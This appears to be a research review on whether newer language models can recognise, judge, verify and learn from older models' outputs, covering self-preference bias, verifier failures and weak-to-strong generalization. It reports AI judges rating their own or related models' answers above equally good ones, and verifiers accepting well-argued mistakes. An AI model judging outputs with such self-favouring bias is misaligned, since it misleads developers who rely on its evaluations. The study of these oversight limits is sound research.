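No published experiment appears to have tested whether a current model can pick out its own writing when it is mixed with that of several generations of its predecessors. The closest results come from experiments designed to test other things, and they mostly show models confusing their own text with that of related models. GPT-4 found its predecessor's summaries as hard to distinguish from its own as an unrelated model's. Llama 3 mostly lost its ability to distinguish its text from that of other models, including Llama 2, once length was no longer a clue. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identified its base model's summaries as its own.

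Those tests also asked the model to find its own text. To recognize a predecessor's text, the model would have to rule itself out as the writer and then identify the predecessor. The second step depends on the same exposure to the predecessor's writing that attribution by style requires.

A developer that has kept its old models could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would have each generation answer the same prompts, match the answers for length and quality, and then compare the newest model's stated judgments about them with the probabilities it assigns them. If the answers of older models are less familiar to the newest model, it should confuse its own answers most often with those of its immediate predecessor and least often with those of the oldest model. That would fit the attribution results, in which readers identified the oldest models best, though the cause would be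 different.

### Preferring one's own work

Recognition matters to developers partly because they use models as judges, and a judge may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own outputs above others that are equally good or better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured the tendency in medicine. Eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every model did this, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor telling the judges which model wrote each one explained the effect.

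Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and both passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples. The better a model became at recognition, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. The summaries hadn't improved, since judges slightly preferred those from before the training.

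In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other the labels made no clear difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) extended this kind of test to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that labels could bias judges in either direction.

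Believing that a text is its own can therefore sway a judge, but a judge can also favor familiar work without that belief. A model presumably writes what it considers good, so its answers will tend to meet its own standards. The judges that Awuni and colleagues studied favored their own families even though they never saw their own text. They came from four model families of 2024 and compared pairs of answers from different families, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows what share of the judges' support each family's answers received, with 50% meaning an even split.

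| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each family got about 3 to 8 points more from its own judge than from the others. Comparing only the scores that one judge gave to different families can hide or exaggerate this preference. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7%, slightly less than the 50.1% average it gave the other families, but still more than the other judges gave Yi. The Qwen judge gave its own family 16 points more than the rest, but about half of that difference arose because every judge rated Qwen's answers highly.

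Familiarity probably accounts for much of the bias. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for how probable each judge found each answer, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the bias, because texts that a judge finds probable may also differ in other ways. Controlling for human ratings left the effect almost unchanged, so there was no sign that the favored answers were better.

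Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models favor weaker models from their own families when judging. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models compared feedback on stories, some of it written by smaller models from their own families. Relative to the other judges, the Gemma and Llama judges raised their smaller relatives' win rates by 3.8% and 2.6%, but the Qwen judge lowered its relative's by 2.8%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that frontier judges were more lenient toward their own families. Judging whether an answer is safe for a child may depend less on taste than judging writing does.

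An older model can also be biased toward newer ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model that handles both images and text, tended to favor its own successors. The successors probably inherited some of its style, since it was trained before they existed and can't have learned their style from examples.

Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

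A developer that uses its newest model to compare its own answers with its predecessor's therefore risks overstating the improvement. If the same model compares the predecessor with a rival company's model, the predecessor's score may be a few points too high. The developer can check for both errors by having judges from other model families grade the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did. It should also show every pair in both orders, because the judges in that study picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed.

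## Finding a weaker model's mistakes

A reader can notice differences between answers without noticing mistakes, contrary to Premise 4. For example, a judge can favor an answer because its wording is familiar, without checking whether the answer is right. Similarly, a reader who could name the model behind every answer, and knew that one model was wrong 70% of the time, could reject all of that model's answers and be right 70% of the time without knowing which ones were good.

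### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and critiques them. They trained OpenAI's models of the time to do all three, mostly on summaries of one aspect of a passage. One passage about a quiet king turned out to describe the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game. A model can discriminate by just answering "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw, but to critique the summary it has to say what the flaw is.

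The researchers compared these abilities by measuring how much each improved the model's answers. The model wrote two answers to the same question. To measure discrimination, they kept the answer the model rated less likely to have a flaw. To measure critiquing, they had the model criticize both answers, had a person rate how serious each valid criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

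Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives two independent answers to each question. Both answers are right in 36% of pairs and both are wrong in 16%, so choosing between them matters only in the remaining 48%. All the numbers here are invented.

| What decides between the two answers | Right choice in mixed pairs | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 60.0% |
| The model's critiques, rated by a person | 65% | 67.2% |
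| The model's own yes-or-no judgment | 80% | 74.4% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 84.0% |

The 14.4-point gap between generation and discrimination in this example means the model can often recognize its own poor answers. The gap between critiquing and discrimination is 7.2 points, so the model detects more poor answers than it can explain.

In the experiments, discrimination and critiquing both improved on plain generation, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. Discrimination beat critiquing on the summaries, and the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. The researchers concluded that even large models probably had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques. But critiquing did better than discrimination on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions.

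Part of the gap may come from recognizing a writer's style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might tell from the style who wrote a summary, and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. It could then score well on discrimination without having found any error to describe in a critique. A new model judging its predecessor could use style in the same way.

The researchers also had models of different sizes critique one another's summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to critique, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw. Both trends favor having a larger model critique a smaller model's summaries.

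The critics of 2022 were still far from reliable. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead readers. People found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques by the model.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model that can't avoid a mistake may still be able to find it, because checking an answer can take much less work than producing one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 may take many divisions, but someone who is told they are 89 and 97 can check with one multiplication, because this answer includes everything needed to check it.

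Checking many answers requires redoing much of the work. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the only way to check it is to solve the question. Checking a sum takes about as much work as adding the numbers again. To find out what a summary omits, the checker has to read the original passage, and most of the model-written critiques that people used in the 2022 experiment concerned such omissions.

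Checking an answer can even be harder than producing it. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan to solve climate change may require answering complicated economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the climate.

A successor has an advantage over a model checking its own work, because it may have knowledge that its predecessor lacked. A model with enough knowledge to recognize its own mistake might have avoided it. The successor's extra knowledge helps even when checking an answer is as hard as solving the problem, as long as the successor can solve it.

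### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of these advantages using 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was GPT-4o. The researchers took 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and they used the share of correct answers as the measure of its capability. Every verifier then judged eight answers per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible.

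Stronger generators make their mistakes on harder problems, which could distort a comparison between generators. The researchers therefore compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each generator.

Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose somewhat as generators got stronger, while rejection rates fell much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer model that solved more of the difficult problems than Qwen2.5-72B did. The 68% is therefore the closer guide to how well a successor would check its predecessor, but it still means missing almost a third of the mistakes.

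Two of these models belong to the Qwen family, so Qwen2.5-72B might have rejected fewer answers from a related model. That can't explain the general pattern, because rejection rates fell as generators got stronger for nearly every verifier and in all three subject areas. GPT-4o, which is unrelated to the open models, showed the same decline.

Mistakes in the benchmarks could also explain some of the difference. If the answer key to a problem is wrong, every generator will seem to get that problem wrong, so it passes the researchers' selection rule. A strong generator's "wrong" answer is then quite likely to be right, and a verifier that accepts it will appear to have missed an error. This would make strong generators' errors look harder to detect than they are. Zhou and colleagues double-checked whether answers matched the key, but this wouldn't catch a mistake in the key itself. Still, faulty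 keys are unlikely to account for a difference as large as 68% versus 17% unless they affected a great many of the selected problems.

### Why weak models' mistakes show

One of the problems asks for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes will get an even sum. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, one has two 2s and 25 have two odd primes. Only these pairs have an even sum, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

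Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the ten pairs of 2 and an odd prime, which it labeled as having an odd sum. But it then added those pairs to the total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out the correct one.

Near the beginning, GPT-4o wrote that both numbers had to be odd because there is only one even prime, overlooking that both people could pick 2. The rest of its reasoning followed correctly from that mistake and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the faulty step in its explanation and accepted the answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly while checking Llama's solution.

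A verifier can catch Llama's error just by comparing two parts of the text, but to catch GPT-4o's error it must check whether the list of cases is complete, and nothing in the solution prompts that check. A convincing argument may also lead the verifier to follow the same reasoning without applying its own knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether this example was typical by having GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors. They counted contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and solutions that never reached an answer. The share of wrong solutions with such errors fell as generators became more capable. This supports their explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and presumably missed subtle errors too.

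As a possible remedy, the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem before judging the solution. They also tried a prompt that asked it to grade the solution step by step. Rejection rates still declined under both prompts as generators got stronger, so having its own answer to compare doesn't fully protect a verifier from a well-argued mistake.

### What a filter achieves

The most common use of a verifier is to discard the answers it rejects. How accurate the remaining answers are depends on the share p of answers that were right to begin with, the acceptance rate a and the rejection rate r:

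share right after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The following table applies this to 1,000 answers from a weak and a strong generator. The rejection rates of 68% and 17% come from the experiment, and the other rates are assumptions.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right before filtering | 300 | 700 |
| Wrong before filtering | 700 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 97% |
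| Rejection rate | 68% | 17% |
| Right answers kept | 270 | 679 |
| Wrong answers kept | 224 | 249 |
| Share right after filtering | 55% | 73% |

The filter removes 476 of the weak generator's mistakes but only 51 of the strong one's. It raises the weak generator's accuracy by about 25 points and the strong generator's by about three. The weak generator's filtered answers are still less accurate than the strong generator's unfiltered ones. A verifier can be good at finding a predecessor's mistakes and still leave a batch of answers that is nearly half wrong, because the predecessor made so many.

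The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/(1 − r), which is 2.8 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the strong one. For 95% of the weak generator's accepted answers to be right, the odds would have to rise from 3:7 to 19:1, a factor of 44. If the verifier still accepted the same share of right answers, it would need to reject 98% of the mistakes.

Running the filter a second time would multiply the odds by 2.8 again and raise the accuracy to 77%, but only if the second verdicts were independent of the first. A verifier that missed a mistake once will probably miss it again, and a different verifier may miss the same mistakes.

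In the experiment, filtering narrowed the accuracy gap between weak and strong generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. On the same problems, GPT-4o's filter raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as the 95.2% that GPT-4o achieved by solving the problems itself. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer when checking, compared with 482 when solving.

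The choice of verifier mattered most when the generator was weak and the problems were moderately difficult. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank when the generator was strong, because both verifiers then missed most of the mistakes. It also shrank on very easy and very hard problems. This is encouraging for checking predecessors, since the case for using the strongest available verifier is best when the generator is weak.

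A developer can also send uncertain cases to a more trusted check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied systems that combine a cheap automatic verifier with an expensive but trusted check, such as an expert's inspection. The verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They assumed that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Under that assumption, they proved that the best policy rejects answers below one cut-off, accepts those above a higher one and sends the rest to the trusted check.

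The cut-offs depend on how bad each error is compared with using an expert check. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as using ten checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as using four. For an answer with score w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) checks if it is accepted and 4w if it is rejected. Asking the expert uses one check, so accepting is better than asking only if w is above 0.9, and rejecting is better than asking only if w is below 0.25.

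Calibration isn't enough by itself, because the scores also have to be close to 0 or 1 often enough to settle some cases without the expert. If 30% of the weak generator's answers were correct, a verifier that gave every answer a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send all of them to the expert. A well-written mistake that got a score of 0.95, on the other hand, would never reach the expert. For practical use, Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed a version that doesn't assume calibration. It adjusts the cut-offs as the expert's verdicts come in, and it occasionally sends the expert an answer that it would otherwise have accepted or rejected automatically. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, it came close to the accuracy of having the expert check every answer, with far fewer expert checks.

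A score calibrated on one generator's answers may be badly wrong for another's. In the earlier example, an accepted answer had a 55% chance of being right if it came from the weak generator and a 73% chance if it came from the strong one. A predecessor no longer changes, so its developer can measure the new model's acceptance and rejection rates once, on old answers that people have already marked, and reuse those rates for similar tasks.

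### Problems the verifier can't solve

A verifier can also be too strict. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five different colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. Bob picks from six balls, two of which are the color Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct solution because it didn't match.

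Zhou and colleagues found that models accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, while the rate at which they rejected wrong answers showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its explanation contained a mistake in its own solution.

This can make a verifier less accurate than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, then accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because a generator that answers wrongly picks the same option half of the time. Its accuracy, averaged equally over correct and wrong answers, is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten options, the verifier and generator rarely pick the same wrong answer, and the average is about 44%. Some verifiers fell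 below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems, many of which had three or four options.

Models that were better at solving hard problems were not always better at verifying answers to them. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both averaged around 70% as verifiers. On hard problems in the other two subject areas, stronger verifiers did no better. Verification improved steadily with the verifier's problem-solving ability only on problems of medium difficulty.

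This plateau probably isn't permanent. The researchers say it occurs because even their best models often failed to solve these problems. The problems were hard for models available in 2025 or earlier, and a much stronger successor that could solve nearly all of them should be less likely to reject correct answers. It would have the same difficulty with harder problems, but a weak predecessor rarely gets those right, so there would be few correct answers to reject.

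Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model good at verifying answers to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. A developer choosing a model to verify an old model's answers to easy questions would learn little from the candidates' own scores on those questions and should test them as verifiers.

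### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Unlike the leading models of 2026, most of the models in the main experiment answer without reasoning at length first. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These got better at rejecting mistakes as problems became easier, which the other models hadn't done consistently. But they too rejected fewer of the mistakes that stronger generators made, as did Qwen3-235B, the largest open model tested.

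These checks suggest that the relationship between a generator's strength and how easily its mistakes can be detected holds for more than one kind of verifier, but they are a poor guide to the rejection rates to expect today. A current model should catch more than 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical mistakes, but few developers still need to check a model that old. The predecessor of a model released in late 2026 might be only a few months old and much stronger than any generator in the experiment. Its solutions probably contain few contradictions or arithmetic slips, so its successor would have to find subtler mistakes.

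If so, the capability gap matters less than how capable the weaker model already is. A successor could be as far ahead of its predecessor as Qwen2.5-72B was ahead of Llama-3.1-8B and still find a smaller share of its predecessor's mistakes than Qwen found of Llama's. The successor's greater skill at solving problems might make up for this when it can work out the answer itself, but that skill is least likely to help with work that has no agreed answer.

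### Work without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and other models, including several later Claude models, compared them.

The standard of comparison was the opinion of ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

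The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models ranged down to about 41%, and none differed clearly from chance. Claude Opus 5 was near chance on proposals from its predecessor, Opus 4.6, even though it is generally far more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also near chance on these proposals. Both models were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

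With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The results therefore can't show which models are better, and a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance. They do show that models with much greater general capability still fall far short of the researchers' level of agreement.

Baig and colleagues found two causes for some of the failures. First, the order of the proposals affected the models' answers, and reversing it changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Second, models gave too much weight to the question Opus 4.6 was answering when it wrote a proposal, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of their explanations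 relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Removing the question improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have made the less popular choice on most of the other 18 pairs. If this held up on a larger sample, it would be a clear failure of premise 4. The model correctly identified which proposal answered the question more directly, but wrongly treated that as a difference in quality.

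More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it didn't consistently help the other models. Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments had mixed effects. Some models used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, a way to predict that researcher's score without assessing the proposal.

The models may sometimes have been right and the researchers wrong. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. They disagreed most often because they had different expectations about what would work, and next most often because they had different views of what was important. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. They had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE*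 objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

Results look much better for AI when experiments can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding model ran them, and the first model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

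Sherburn tested a newer model than Baig and colleagues did, and tested a different skill. A model that runs experiments can use the results to identify a bad idea and change its approach, while a model that judges a proposal has only the text. Opus 5.5 could therefore be excellent at running experiments and still have trouble finding the flaws in an older model's plan.

Carrying out the proposals would show whether the researchers or the models had chosen better. Opus 4.6 based its proposals on human-written projects that were meant to take four months each, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, testing the benchmark's 50 proposals would take almost 17 years of project time and up to $3 million in computing.

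## Learning from a weaker model's labels without copying its errors

A developer can also train a new model on an old model's answers without asking the new model to judge them. If the old model labels 10,000 questions and gets 3,000 wrong, ordinary training pushes the new model to reproduce all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones. Yet when the new model is stronger, it often becomes more accurate than the old model, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. It must then be correctly answering some questions that the old model gets wrong, so it can't have copied all of the old model's errors. This looks like a form of premise 4, except that the new model shows its sensitivity to mistakes in its own answers rather than by judging the old model's.

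### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a weak model as a stand-in for the people, in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on half of a dataset, using the true answers. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half.
2. They trained a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
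3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the true answers, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 79% and the ceiling model 88%, the student has gained 9 of the 18 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. When the supervisor scores close to the ceiling, a small change in the student's score changes the PGR a lot. In an example from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model 19.6%, so five more correct answers from the student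 would raise the PGR by 0.12.

All the models in the original experiment were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same architecture and pretraining data, but the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The supervisors were therefore smaller models of the same generation, so they are an imperfect substitute for predecessors.

The PGR varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, it was above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. On reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and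 almost never above 0.2.

### Rewarding the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that a student could more easily disagree with its supervisor. Their confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's prediction, f̂ is that prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, and w is the supervisor's label. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. Using this formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded prediction.

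Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 20%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, so the student can still answer "yes". The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to learn the task from the labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss reinforces a student's wrong answers as much as its right ones, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It also relied on knowing that half of the correct answers were "yes", and it suits tasks with only a few possible answers.

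### How much the students copied

The following invented counts, for 1,000 yes-or-no questions, match the earlier example with a PGR of 0.5.

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student gives the same answer | 670 | 180 |
| Student gives the other answer | 30 | 120 |

The student corrects 120 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and adds 30 of its own, so it gets 790 questions right instead of 700. But it repeats the other 180 mistakes, and it agrees with the supervisor on 85% of the questions, although the supervisor is right on only 70%.

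Burns and colleagues found this pattern in all three tasks. After ordinary training, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students had clearly learned some of the errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, so a wider capability gap reduced copying. This is the most encouraging result for premise 2. It is also surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited training data.

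Too much training can also lead a student to learn its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the true answers. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed the same sequence mathematically in small image-recognition networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse.

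### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained the effect with geometry. They considered tasks with numerical answers and treated a model's answers to all the questions as one point in space and the true answers as another. The model's error, measured as the average squared difference between its answers and the true ones, is then the squared distance between the two points.

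The student can produce only some sets of answers, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The proof assumes that the student can produce the true answers and that the collection of sets it can produce is convex, meaning that any blend of two sets in the collection is also in it.

Now draw lines from the student's point to the supervisor's labels and to the truth. The angle between them must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the labels, and convexity guarantees that the student could take that step. Training would then not have found the closest point. With an angle of at least 90 degrees, Pythagoras's theorem gives

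student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the labels.

For example, suppose two essays make the same argument in different words and both deserve a score of 5. The supervisor gives them 8 and 4. The student represents the essays identically, so it has to give them the same score, and 6 fits the two labels best. The supervisor's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the misfit between the student's scores and the supervisor's labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

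If the supervisor had given both essays an 8, the student would have copied that score without improving on it. The supervisor's inconsistency allows the student to improve because the student can't reproduce it.

The gain was close to the misfit in tests on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, where a model chooses between categories.

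But disagreement with a supervisor is a good sign only when the student can represent the truth. If the two essays really deserved 8 and 4, the labels, the student's scores and the misfit would be the same as before, but the supervisor would have no error and the student would have an error of 4. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their strong and weak models, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student lost.

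*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that no amount of unlabelled data can resolve this ambiguity in general. Li and Cai constructed two cases with identical questions, weak labels and trained students, but different true answers. Learning from one of the supervisors reduced the squared error by 3 in one case and increased it by 1 in the other. A limited number of correct labels can show which case applies. The proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a simple model trained on top of a fixed representation.

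*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification by looking at how similar texts are labelled. If the weaker model mislabels a review but correctly labels many paraphrases of it, a student that tends to label paraphrases alike would get many of them wrong by fitting the wrong label, so training favours the correct one.

They tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor, a rule that labelled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% in any of five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student's worst run 35%. Paraphrases connected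 wrongly labelled reviews to correctly labelled ones less closely in the positive group, as the theory would predict.

A student may not need to be more capable than its teacher to avoid copying the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations relied on the student having more capacity than its teacher, more heavily restricted training, or early stopping. It studies a simple case with none of these advantages, where the number of examples the teacher labels is important.

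### Errors that are easy to learn

A student is most likely to copy errors that follow a simple pattern. In the film-review example, a student that only counted words could reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else. Training on the rule's labels would not correct any of the rule's mistakes in that student.

Burns and colleagues gave student models labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, the students became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could imitate it perfectly and improved little on its labels. In another test, the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

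The researchers also made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss, from about 0.8 to 0.05. The students could still do better, as they had without the added sentence, but the training rewarded them for repeating the verdict.

In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on systematically biased labels doesn't converge on the truth as the data grows. Such biases are common in practice, according to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which gives the example of labels that depend partly on a person's demographic group.

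Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining hadn't specifically taught the student models in their 2023 study to imitate weak models, whereas a future model would probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. They expected this to make human errors easier to copy. The same concern now applies to the errors of weaker predecessors, because recent pretraining data contains so much machine-written text. Exposure to this text helps a model identify an older model as the author, but it could also make the older model's errors easier to learn.

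### Newer models and failures

A student can have a high PGR even if it learned little from the labels, because PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy rather than the student's own accuracy before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the student's accuracy before training as well. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest models in the same two families.

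| | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on weak labels chosen by a scorer | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on true answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

By the usual formula, both students would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.8 without any training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels gave the Qwen student most of the improvement it would have gained from true answers, but gave the OLMo student only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points. Choosing the labels more carefully closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

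Similarly, in the original chess results, some strong students that learned from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without the extra training. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor and still be made worse by the supervisor's labels.

Students can also be less accurate than their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose supervisors had learned from one kind of image and then labelled another. On 11 of 19 types of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. A developer could have the same problem if it used an old model to label a kind of task that became common only after that model was trained.

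In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a test that did use a predecessor as the supervisor, with Qwen3-4B-Base trained on labels from the much older Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then spent five more days on the problem and reached 0.97.

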